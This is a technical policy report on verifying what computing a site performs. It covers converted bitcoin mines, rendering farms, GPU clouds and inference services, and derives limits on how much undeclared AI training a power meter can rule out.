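| Efficiency of the machines | Hash rate on 50 MW | Bitcoins per day | Income per MWh |
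|---|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH (newest) | 3.33 EH/s | 1.45 | $72 |
| 20 J/TH | 2.50 EH/s | 1.09 | $54 |
| 30 J/TH (about 2021) | 1.67 EH/s | 0.73 | $36 |

An estimate of what a mine should have earned must use the mining difficulty for the dates being checked. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) gives a low of 124.93 trillion in mid-June, rising to 148.36 trillion in October. The same mine running at the same power would have earned nearly a fifth more bitcoin at the June difficulty than at the October one.

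If the mine works alone, the number of blocks it finds also depends on luck. At 0.24% of the network it would find about 31 blocks in 90 days, and chance alone would often move that by five or six in either direction. Most mines avoid this by joining a pool, which combines the hash rate of many miners. Each miner sends the pool its near misses, which are hashes that meet an easier target than the real one, and many pools pay a fixed amount for each. The near misses arrive constantly, so the pool can estimate the miner's hash rate through the day. The pool's records are more useful to a verifier than the coins, and they come from a company other than the operator.

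The table's last column gives another test. A mine with machines at 20 J/TH loses money on every hour in which power costs more than $54 per MWh, or 5.4 cents per kWh. On 29 October, when a bitcoin cost about $81,000, the break-even price was about $72. A rational miner switches off above that level, and one with a cheap long-term contract may do better by selling the power back, as Riot did. A declared mine that runs straight through price spikes, or that sits in a region where industrial power costs 10 cents, deserves a closer look. At 10 cents the 50 MW site would lose around $55,000 a day on electricity alone. (There are innocent reasons for this as well: some governments subsidise miners' power, some contracts forbid resale, and some owners are simply slow to turn off machines that no longer pay.)

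Like the other figures, payouts show that hashing was done but not that it was done at this site, because an operator with several mines may direct all of them to one pool account. Comparing the pool's records with the site's electricity meter would help. When the site cuts its power for a grid peak, the hash rate that the pool receives should fall at the same moment and by the expected amount. The comparison is more convincing if the verifier chooses when to switch the machines off and observes which hall shuts down.

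### Conversions from 2024 to 2026

The table also shows why miners have been leaving the business. In mid-July Core Scientific (2026) was billing AI customers for 437 MW, which it expected to bring in about $635 million a year. That is $1.45 million per MW a year, or $166 per MWh if the tenants use their full power all the time. Mining at 20 J/TH earns about a third of that, and the miner also has to buy the machines.

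Of the companies covered here, Core Scientific has gone furthest in converting to AI hosting. Tully traces the miners' rush into this business to March 2024, when Core Scientific agreed to turn a facility in Austin, Texas, into an AI data centre for CoreWeave. Larger contracts followed, and two years later the company had connected about 350 MW of power for CoreWeave and expected to reach 590 MW by early 2027. The capacity it bills for rose from 225 MW in the first quarter of 2026 to 395 MW in the second. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives a figure of 485 MW for the third. Core Scientific has also signed 15-year agreements connected with the chipmaker AMD for another 530 MW across five sites.

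Some of this is new construction. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion* lists new campuses in Oklahoma and Georgia alongside expansions at existing sites. The decline in mining gives a rough idea of how much power has changed use. Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* reports that Core Scientific's own hash rate fell from 20.4 to 16.3 EH/s in the year to autumn 2025. At 20 J/TH, the lost 4.1 EH/s corresponds to 82 MW.

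Keel, which was called Bitfarms until April 2026, is at an earlier stage. The first working mine it is converting is an 18 MW site at Moses Lake, Washington. The company ordered the main equipment in late 2025 and planned to finish in December 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Keel Infrastructure Corp. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Its Panther Creek site in Pennsylvania was to get 50 MW by the end of 2026 and another 300 MW by the end of 2027.

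In August Keel shut down all its American mining. Jaupi (2026), in *Keel Abandons Bitcoin Mining in Full AI Pivot After Q2 Miss*, put the combined capacity of the three sites at 478 MW. That figure must include capacity the company has secured for later, because its mining machines could not have used it all. According to Quartr's *Keel Infrastructure (KEEL) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), Keel expected its hash rate to fall from 14 EH/s to about 5 during 2026. Even at 30 J/TH, the full 14 EH/s would need only 420 MW, some of it in Canada. Announced capacity is an upper limit on a site's load, which is often much lower.

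Other miners have taken similar steps. Riot began developing 112 MW for AI and similar work at Corsicana, Texas, in 2025, while its bitcoin output was still growing. Kansal (2025) cites forecasts of 5,612 coins for that year. Cipher Digital recorded its first revenue from an AI lease in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). TeraWulf leased 72.5 MW at its Lake Mariner mine in New York to the Emirati company Core42 in late 2024. In 2025 it leased over 360 MW there to Fluidstack, a cloud company, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Hut 8 also signed with Fluidstack for 245 MW in Louisiana, but at a new site.

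### What the builders have to change

The most valuable thing a mine offers is its grid connection, so much of the conversion to AI hosting is closer to rebuilding. Core Scientific had to restate its accounts for 2024 and most of 2025 because it had kept assets on its books at full value after committing to demolish them.

A typical mine is a long shed with racks of machines along the walls and large fans that pull outside air through them. The machines tolerate heat and dust, and the site usually has no backup power because a blackout costs the owner only some income. A GB200 rack of AI chips uses as much power as about 37 Antminer mining machines, in a cabinet less than a metre wide. Air can't carry that much heat away, so builders have to install pumps, heat exchangers, outdoor coolers, and pipes that bring liquid to the chips. The rack also weighs well over a tonne, which some shed floors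 can't support.

Tenants usually want batteries and diesel generators as well, so that a power failure doesn't interrupt service to their customers. They also need optical fibre, often along two separate routes, whereas a mine can report its work to a mining pool over a modest internet connection. Much of the cooling and backup equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

All this makes AI halls expensive. BriefGlance's *Keel's High-Stakes AI Pivot* puts the Moses Lake order for modular cooling and power equipment at $128 million, or $7.1 million for each of its 18 MW. TeraWulf told investors in 2025 to expect $8 million to $10 million per MW. A mine's buildings and electrical equipment generally cost less than $1 million per MW. At Keel's price, 50 MW would cost over $350 million excluding chips, and 35,700 H100s at $25,000 each would add about $900 million. The tenant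 may also pay for part of the building work. CoreWeave funded $226 million of the $279 million that Core Scientific spent on capital projects in the last quarter of 2025.

Not every item on this list is required for training. Sites have generators and spare fibre routes because paying customers demand reliability. Someone training a model in secret could accept a few interruptions and restart from saved weights, so a site without generators might still be a training site. Cooling is harder to do without. Air can cool H100s, but it must be cleaner and better controlled than the air in most mining sheds.

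### Half-converted sites

A mine that has converted only part of its load to AI is the hardest to check. Its permits, grid registration and press coverage all describe a bitcoin mine, it receives real mining payouts, and an inspector who visits the older halls will see thousands of ASIC miners. Hyperscale Data's site in Michigan is a small public example. The company's filings from 2025 describe a facility of about 30 MW that mines bitcoin and also hosts AI customers.

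Suppose the pool records show that the 50 MW site earns 0.73 bitcoins a day. It could earn that by using all 50 MW on machines that run at 30 J/TH, or by using only 33 MW on machines that run at 20 J/TH. The second case would leave 17 MW for something else, enough to run about 12,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days. A verifier couldn't tell the two cases apart from the earnings alone. A list of the machines by model, supported by a count on site, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

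Core Scientific's accounts show how quickly the balance can shift. Its results separate the cost of power for AI tenants from the cost of power for its own mining and for mining machines that it hosts for others:

| Quarter | Power for AI tenants | Power for mining | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $3.5 million | $33.9 million | 9% |
| Q4 2025 | $6.2 million | $31.3 million | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | $21.1 million | $30.6 million | 41% |
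| Q2 2026 | $35.1 million | $20.2 million | 63% |

Electricity prices differ between sites, so these shares of the power bill only approximate shares of the electricity used. But bitcoin mining fell from about 90% of the bill in mid-2025 to a minority of it a year later, and a verifier working from an annual declaration could miss nearly the whole change. The company charges its tenants for their power, so it must have some way of measuring it separately from its own. Readings from those meters for each hall would be much more useful than the single total at the substation.

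During conversion to AI hosting, even an honest site's power figures can look inconsistent with its accounts. Core Scientific had energised about 350 MW for CoreWeave by early March 2026 but reported only 225 MW of billing for that quarter. Some delay is normal because engineers test new halls before customers pay for them, often with electric heaters that draw as much power as the future servers. A hall that draws several megawatts before any rent appears in the accounts may therefore contain only heaters, or it may already be running computers.

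Mining can continue beside the new halls after it becomes unprofitable, even if it isn't a cover for another use. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million. Only $17.9 million of that cost was electricity, less than the mining revenue, and much of the rest was depreciation on machines the company already owned, so turning them off would have lost it more money. Core Scientific also said that it would convert its remaining mines while keeping its access to power. A miner may worry that it will lose access to a crowded grid if it stops drawing electricity.

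Mining stopped at Keel's American sites by August 2026, and in the spring the company expected revenue from new leases to start only in 2027. In between, construction, testing and perhaps some early equipment would explain a modest load. If one of those sites drew tens of megawatts for several weeks this winter, neither bitcoin mining nor a paying tenant would explain it, and the verifier would have good grounds to ask for an inspection.

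Once a conversion is complete, the former miner may not know what its site is computing. For example, Core Scientific provides the building, power and cooling, CoreWeave installs the accelerators, and CoreWeave's customers decide what to run on them. Core Scientific can truthfully declare "AI hosting" without knowing whether a given hall is being used to train a model or to answer questions from the public. The verifier would at least learn from the lease which tenant to ask next.

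## GPU rental clouds, rendering farms and inference services

A company that leases a hall full of accelerators, such as a converted mine, may say that it renders films, rents out chips by the hour, or answers customers' questions with a trained AI model. All three are real businesses, but they need very different amounts of power. Film rendering uses a few megawatts, while a rental cloud or an inference service could use all the power available at almost any site.

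### Rendering farms

Rendering turns a digital scene into finished frames by calculating how light travels through it. Each server can work on a frame without waiting for the others, so studios spread the job over thousands of ordinary machines. The first *Avatar* film, released in 2009, needed more than 4,300 servers with nearly 35,000 processor cores, according to Scientific American's *Reality Bytes*. If each server drew 400 watts, which is a guess for machines of that age, together they would have drawn about 1.7 MW.

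Studios rarely report their farms' power use in megawatts, so the later figures also have to be estimated from core counts. CRN's *Pixar’s ‘Elemental’ Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says* reports that a 2023 Pixar film required 153,000 cores, or about 1,600 processors if each has 96 cores. AMD's 96-core processor draws up to 360 watts. Doubling this to account for memory, fans and cooling gives 7.5 watts per core, or 1.1 MW for the whole farm.

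The largest rendering job with good figures is *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022). Data Center Dynamics reported that the effects company Wētā needed more than its entire data centre for the film, so it rented computers from Amazon. TVBEurope reported 3.3 billion thread-hours of rented work, with a peak of over a million virtual CPUs. A virtual CPU is usually one of two threads on a core, so the peak was about 500,000 cores. At 7.5 watts per core, they would draw about 4 MW, though older chips might draw twice that.

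By the same figures, the rented work comes to 1.65 billion core-hours, or about 12 GWh at 7.5 watts per core. A 50 MW farm could finish it in ten days, or in three weeks with the older chips. Hardly anyone makes even one such film a year, and the farm would need about 18 to 35 to stay busy.

For the next film in the series, Wētā estimated that the final rendering would have taken a single processor over 140,000 years, according to fxguide's *From capture to compute*. If "processor" means one core, that is 1.2 billion core-hours, in line with the previous film. If it means a whole 96-core chip, the job would have occupied a 50 MW site for two years, which is hard to believe. A verifier who finds a number like this in a declaration should ask whether the operator was counting cores or chips.

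A 50 MW load is therefore too large for rendering to explain. Rendering could explain a 5 MW load, but 5 MW of H100s could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under three months. At that size, the type of chip is a better test than the size of the load. Pixar's farm runs on ordinary server processors, according to *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026), an account by AMD, a supplier. The studio began using GPUs for some final frames only with *Toy Story 5*, and that part of its software needs Nvidia chips. In Pixar's tests, adding two RTX A6000 graphics cards to a server made one scene render up to ten times faster than it did with the old software.

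Those cards can also train models, at roughly a sixth of the H100's speed, so a modern render farm may contain some hardware suitable for training. It shouldn't contain many H100s, which are expensive and poorly suited to rendering because they lack the circuits that speed up ray tracing (following the paths of light).

An operator might also call AI video generation "rendering". In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ of GPU energy per generated clip. If 30 of the site's 50 MW reached the GPUs, it could make over two million of the most energy-intensive clips a day. That load would be believable if the site had customers for that many clips, but the verifier should treat it as inference rather than rendering.

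### What a rental cloud can see of its tenants

Wētā met its shortage by renting, and GPU clouds exist to serve that kind of need. The provider buys accelerators and rents them to customers by the hour or for years at a time. Demand is certainly large enough to fill 50 MW. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half, with everyone else using the rest.

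The explanation "our customers use it", like Core Scientific's "AI hosting", can be true of any load. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made deals from May to October 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX could accurately describe all of that as renting chips to a customer.

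How much an operator knows about its customers' computing depends on what it supplies. Many sites offer colocation, in which several companies put their own servers in one building. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) puts colocation at over 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The paper is about espionage, but its point that colocation operators rarely advertise who their tenants are also matters to a verifier. A provider that owns the chips knows more than a colocation operator, and one that runs the model for its customers knows still more.

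| What the operator supplies | What it can see without reading customer data |
|---|---|
| Space, power and cooling | Tenant's name, power drawn by each rack or hall |
| Whole servers | Also the number and type of chips, hours rented, traffic between servers |
| Managed clusters | Also when each job starts and stops, how many chips it uses, how much it stores |
| A hosted model | Also which model runs and how many tokens go in and out |

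*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea that cloud providers could use their records to help regulators. Besides record keeping, it discusses "workload classification", which means working out what kind of job a customer is running, and "compute accounting", which means working out how much computation the job takes. Both can rely mostly on information that providers already hold for billing and maintenance, such as the number of chips a customer uses, which they would still know if the customer's data were encrypted.

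Compute accounting is the easier of the two. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, or 3,200 H100s rented for 90 days. The 50 MW site has 35,700 H100s, so at most 11 customers could rent that many at the same time. The provider could find these customers from its invoices and would need to look further only at them, provided that no customer has split its order between several names, which identity checks would have to establish.

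The bill doesn't show whether those customers are training. Classification has to use other signs. Training tends to keep a fixed block of chips busy day and night and to move far more data between servers than out of the building, whereas a chatbot's traffic follows its users' waking hours. (Experiments with chip measurements have tested how well software can separate the two.)

A request for thousands of closely connected chips has become a weaker sign of training since 2024, because some models are now too big for one server. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes running Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. It doesn't fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips, so even a customer who only wants to use the model has to split it across servers that exchange data constantly.

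Large customers seem to believe that providers can learn a lot about their operations. According to Forlini, Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so this is weak evidence of what providers look at. The prospectus also describes software that assigns Anthropic's work to different chips at different cloud companies. Each provider would therefore see only part of the computation, and the mix of work at any one site could change without a new lease.

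A provider that hosts the model itself can better explain what its power load is for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models on their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips, in which case it could not switch them to research. If the contract and access rights confirm this, the verifier can rule out that the developer is using that part of the load for training. The provider could still train its own models on those chips.

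No American rule requires providers to collect any of this information for a verifier. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify who uses their servers to train AI models, but Shah and Feldman call the proposal "effectively dead".

### The demand for inference

Inference is the hardest declared use to reject because it runs on the same accelerators as training and demand for it is enormous. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's statement that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, very likely counting both input and output tokens. It also cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

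Smaller companies handle large volumes too. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day in mid-July, up from 15 trillion in April, according to the investment site I/O Fund.

Much of the growth comes from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling other programs and reading the results. At each step, an agent rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far, so its requests have very long inputs and short outputs. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of its staff's coding agents, in which the median request to one model had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Quilici and colleagues say this kind of work now dominates commercial inference.

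Programmers' use of AI alone could create demand for many sites. Epoch AI counts about 30 million software engineers worldwide, of whom roughly 47% used AI daily in mid-2025. If all these daily users used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

### What 50 MW of inference should produce

A verifier can estimate the output of a declared inference service, much as it can for a bitcoin mine. Epoch AI modelled Nvidia's GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token, and calibrated its estimates against 111 benchmark runs. It estimates that a rack of 72 accelerators produces about 400,000 output tokens per second when requests have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

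The 50 MW site has room for 22,700 of these accelerators, or 315 racks, so it should produce

315 × 400,000 ≈ 126 million output tokens per second,

or about 10.9 trillion a day. Dividing 50 million watts by 126 million tokens per second gives 0.4 joules per output token, with cooling and other overheads included. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, charges $4 per million output tokens, which would bring in $44 million a day.

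Longer inputs change the result dramatically, because the chips have more to read before and during each answer. The lower rows assume that output at this site falls in the same proportion as in Epoch AI's estimates for the world's stock of GB200 and GB300 chips:

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per day | Energy per output token | Revenue per day at $4 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
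| 8,000 and 1,000 | 10.9 trillion | 0.4 J | $44 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 3.3 trillion | 1.3 J | $13 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.27 trillion | 16 J | $1.1 million |

Laboratory measurements support the first row fairly well. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, a smaller model that uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token, on a B200. The GPU used 0.15 joules per output token in ordinary conversation and 0.31 when the model reasoned at length. They cite estimates that accelerators account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power. At 60%, the whole site would use 0.25 to 0.52 joules per token. The agreement is partly luck, since the models, number formats and request lengths all differ.

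The last row probably understates what a real service could do, because Epoch AI treated each request as new. An agent's successive requests repeat most of their input, and a well-run service stores and reuses the calculations for the repeated part.

The figures also assume a site that is always full, and real services run far below that level. Counting input tokens, the site in the first row would process 1.1 billion tokens per second, nearly as many as Google reported for all its platforms, yet Google has far more than 50 MW of computing. Services keep spare chips for busy hours, and many run models larger than Kimi K2.6. An honest operator could therefore serve only a small fraction of the tokens in the table, and a verifier who flagged every shortfall would flag almost every operator.

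The $44 million is just as unrealistic. Forlini gives Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, so this one modest site would be earning a third as much as the whole company. Rent gives a better estimate of revenue. Assuming each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 22,700 of them cost $1.6 million a day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. At the same ratio, this site's revenue would be $2.8 million a day.

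An operator that earned much less than $1.6 million a day from 50 MW would have to explain who was paying for the chips. The explanation could be ordinary, such as free users, a new service that is still short of customers, or staff use. Epoch AI notes that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is 2 trillion a day, about 2% of what the site could process if each request had 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Staff use alone is therefore not a convincing explanation for 50 MW unless the company is many times as large as Meta or uses its models very differently.

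### Why the energy per token varies so much

The table varies only the length of the request, but energy per token also depends on several other things, including how many requests the chips handle together. Each time a chip fetches the model's weights from memory, it can use them to produce one customer's next token or hundreds of customers' tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. In the extreme case in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a single agent working through its steps in order, with pauses while other programs ran, used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded service on the same test system.

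If the verifier knows the model and the lengths of the requests, a formula can narrow the range of expected energy use. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) split the energy of a request into the energy used to read the input, calculate the next token, and look back over the stored results of earlier tokens. They derived how each part grows with the length of the request and the shape of the model, then tested the formula on measurements of 13 models running on H100s and found an average error of 12%.

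By the same formula, a typical agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Storing and reusing earlier calculations reduces this to 4.8 times, because the chips no longer have to reprocess the repeated input. They must still read the stored results for every new token.

Even a 12% error is 6 MW at a 50 MW site, enough to power about 4,300 H100s. The formula also covers only models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes Kimi K2.6 and many other large models in service. It doesn't account for batch size either. A verifier would do better to measure the operator's own service on its own chips, using real requests.

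*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once. The test replays recorded coding sessions, doubling the number of simultaneous agents until answers become too slow, and then searches for the exact limit. Dividing that limit by the measured power of the accelerators gives the number of agents per megawatt. If an operator declared 30 MW of accelerator power for coding agents, the verifier could compare the number of agents per megawatt in the site's busiest hour with the benchmark figure. The benchmark figure would have to be recent, because the firm found that people were improving the software for one of its test models almost daily.

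### How much computing goes to training

A developer that both trains and serves models may use any given site for either, so a verifier can start from the developer's overall spending. According to Epoch AI, press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference, so training and research together made up about 69%. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI uses a reported $4.1 billion for training and calculates $2.7 billion for inference from the company's gross margin, a split of 60% to 40%.

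These shares may already be out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the reported total for all of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year. As Sacra points out, the quarterly total covers more than serving customers, so the ratio of revenue to computing spending doesn't show how much was inference.

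Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a very different figure, with inference accounting for up to 90% of a model's life-cycle energy. The two are compatible, because a popular model may use most of its lifetime energy answering questions while the company that made it uses even more energy developing new models. The company figures are more relevant to a verifier, and they suggest that a leading developer that declares only inference at all its sites is leaving out a large part of its work.

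"Training" in these accounts also covers more than the single long run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which leave chips idle more often than final runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A research site might therefore have an irregular load and never perform a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if its work was essential to a model that another site trained.

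### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from inference, because the model generates its attempts at a task with the same computation it uses to serve customers. The share of computing spent on these attempts depends on how many the developer uses and how efficiently the chips run.

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write attempts at a task, then updates the model's weights using those attempts. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for 25% of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt. Writing takes a larger share of the chips' time because decoding uses them inefficiently. If decoding runs at 8% of peak speed and the weight updates run at 40%, writing takes 62% of the time. If the developer also keeps only one attempt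 in four for the update, writing rises to 57% of the arithmetic and 87% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, but in the last case a site that ran reinforcement learning for a whole month would spend only about four days of it updating weights.

A rule that counted only the computation in weight updates would miss the computation used to generate text for training. In the last example, a project with 10²⁵ FLOP of updates would have used another 1.3 × 10²⁵ to produce the attempts. Lawmakers have partly anticipated this. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts activities meant to improve a model before its release, including the generation of synthetic data, and California's SB 53 includes later reinforcement learning in its total. Those definitions establish what a developer should add up, but they don't help a verifier at a site where the chips only generate text while chips at another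 site update the weights.

Inference can produce training data without any reinforcement learning. Developers often train a new model on text generated by an older or larger one, a method called distillation. Running at full capacity on short requests, the 50 MW site would generate 42 trillion tokens in about four days, as much text as the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example needed for its training run, though not all of it would be worth training on. A service may also keep its customers' conversations and use them for training months later, in which case nobody could have classified the computation correctly when it happened.

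An operator could truthfully declare that a site does only inference while the site does much of the work of making a new model. A rule that covered only "training" would miss that site. To cover it, the rule would have to make operators declare how many tokens went to outside customers and how many the developer kept for its own models. The chips do the same work in both cases, so the verifier would have to check these figures by tracing where the text went.

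## What total electricity use can prove

To compare a site's metered energy with what its declared work should have used, a verifier needs to know how much energy each unit of work takes, and the operator partly controls that figure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a formula for how much computation an operator could hide this way, and measured its inputs on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They concluded that a verifier can rule out very little from the energy total alone, but could rule out a good deal by also knowing certain other facts about the site.

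### Why one total fits many amounts of computation

A chip uses energy mostly when its transistors switch, and the same nominal operation (one multiplication or addition) can switch many transistors or few. The energy per operation is on the scale of picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draws 1 watt.

Number format has the largest effect on the energy used per operation, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. The lowest-energy combination, in 8-bit integers, used 0.79 pJ per operation, and the highest-energy one, in 32-bit decimals, used 19.5 pJ. Format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

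Power draw also depends on the values of the numbers, even when the format and the program stay the same. If each number resembles the one before it, fewer bits flip and the chip uses less power. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100 multiplying two large matrices in 64-bit arithmetic drew 239 W when every entry in a matrix was the same and 398 W when the entries were random, although the speed differed by only 4%. On newer chips the values can change the speed considerably. A team comparing two ways of running a model on Nvidia's B300 found that one seemed faster only because its test had used different weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that setting the weights to zero cut the time for one type of multiplication by 39%. That was a single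 run without power readings, so the cause is uncertain.

Voltage is the third factor. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that operators can choose the clock speed on AMD and Nvidia chips, and the hardware then adjusts the voltage. Limiting a chip's power has a similar effect. One study reviewed in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) cut the energy for inference on an A100 by 23% by lowering its power limit from 250 W to 175 W.

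A chip draws power even when it isn't computing, and the amount depends on its state. An H100 draws 72 W with no program loaded and 122 W with one loaded and waiting, according to measurements in *The Model Parking Tax* (2026). Across the 35,700 H100s at the 50 MW site, that difference adds up to 1.8 MW.

The same total electricity use could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. No single factor for converting energy into operations removes this ambiguity. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that assuming a fixed energy per operation on a B200 gave errors of up to 25%, even though the tests covered only the kinds of programs used in AI.

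### Deriving the limit

The derivation is for one chip watched for a time T. Some symbols differ from the paper's (its γ is g here), but the argument is the same.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| F | Peak operations per second in the declared format | 312 × 10¹² |
| h | Declared work as a share of what the chip could do in the time, F × T | Up to the operator |
| L, H | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
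| c | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| U | Uncertainty in idle power | 41.2 W |
| g | Peak speed in the hidden work's format, divided by F | 2 |

Suppose that the operator declares D operations and secretly performs another X. The meter records

total energy = energy for D + energy for X + idle energy.

The verifier knows D but none of the three terms on the right. An honest operator might have had expensive data and a high idle draw, so the verifier has to accept any total up to H × D plus the highest plausible idle energy. If the declared work really cost only L per operation and the idle draw was really at its lowest, the difference is available for hidden work:

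c × X ≤ (H − L) × D + U × T.

Dividing both sides by c × F × T turns the hidden work into a share of the chip's capacity:

hidden share ≤ [(H − L) ÷ c] × h + U ÷ (c × F).

The first bracket is s, the number of hidden operations that could fit within the uncertainty about the energy used by each declared operation. The last term is b, the hidden work that could fit within the uncertainty about idle power. The energy limit is therefore **s h + b**.

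Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes at least a share h of that time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs g times as fast, the time limit is (1 − h) g. Both limits apply, so an operator could hide at most the smaller of the two.

As h increases, the energy limit rises, because more declared work provides more cover, and the time limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is where the two lines cross, at h = (g − b) ÷ (s + g), where both limits equal g (s + b) ÷ (s + g).

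### The A100 result

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic and that the verifier could check this, so L and H come from their 16-bit measurements alone. For U, they took 25 power readings of an A100 in five idle states. The readings ran from 62.9 W to 96.2 W, and they widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for errors in the chip's power sensor.

The researchers measured the energy used by hidden work in a separate experiment. They filled a ten-second window with a fixed burst of declared work, increasing amounts of extra work, and idle time. The slope of energy against the number of extra operations gave the energy per extra operation. For 8-bit integers it was 0.53 pJ, and they used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the confidence range. This is a lower bound on the energy hidden work needs, because the extra work in the experiment was multiplying zeros,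 which achieves nothing.

The rest is arithmetic:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

worst case = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at h = 0.42.

Declared work at 42% of capacity is 131 trillion operations a second, which could draw from 144 W to 287 W. That range leaves 143 W unexplained, and idle power adds another 41 W, for a total of 184 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's peak in the declared format.

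A share above 1 means that the operator could hide more operations than the whole chip could have performed running only declared-format work. This is possible because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the A100 performs 8-bit ones twice as fast. At h = 0.42 or higher, the unexplained energy is enough to power hidden work for all the remaining time, so the meter reading adds nothing to what the verifier could have worked out from the chip's specifications. Real training runs get about 40% of peak, so an honest declaration of a busy site will often be close to the worst point.

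The meter is much more useful when the declared work is light. At h = 0.1, the energy limit is 0.47 and the time limit is 1.8, so the energy total rules out about three-quarters of what the time limit alone would allow.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that real chips may not reach. It assumes every quantity is at its worst value at once, and it uses Nvidia's published speeds. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached, g falls from 2 to 1.25 and the worst case falls to 0.91. To test how much of the limit an actual schedule could use, they also built runs with hidden work whose total energy matched that of honest runs. The energy test flagged none of them. The run with the most hidden work used 0.41 of the chip's capacity for it at h = 0.216, where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is a lot of undeclared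 computing.

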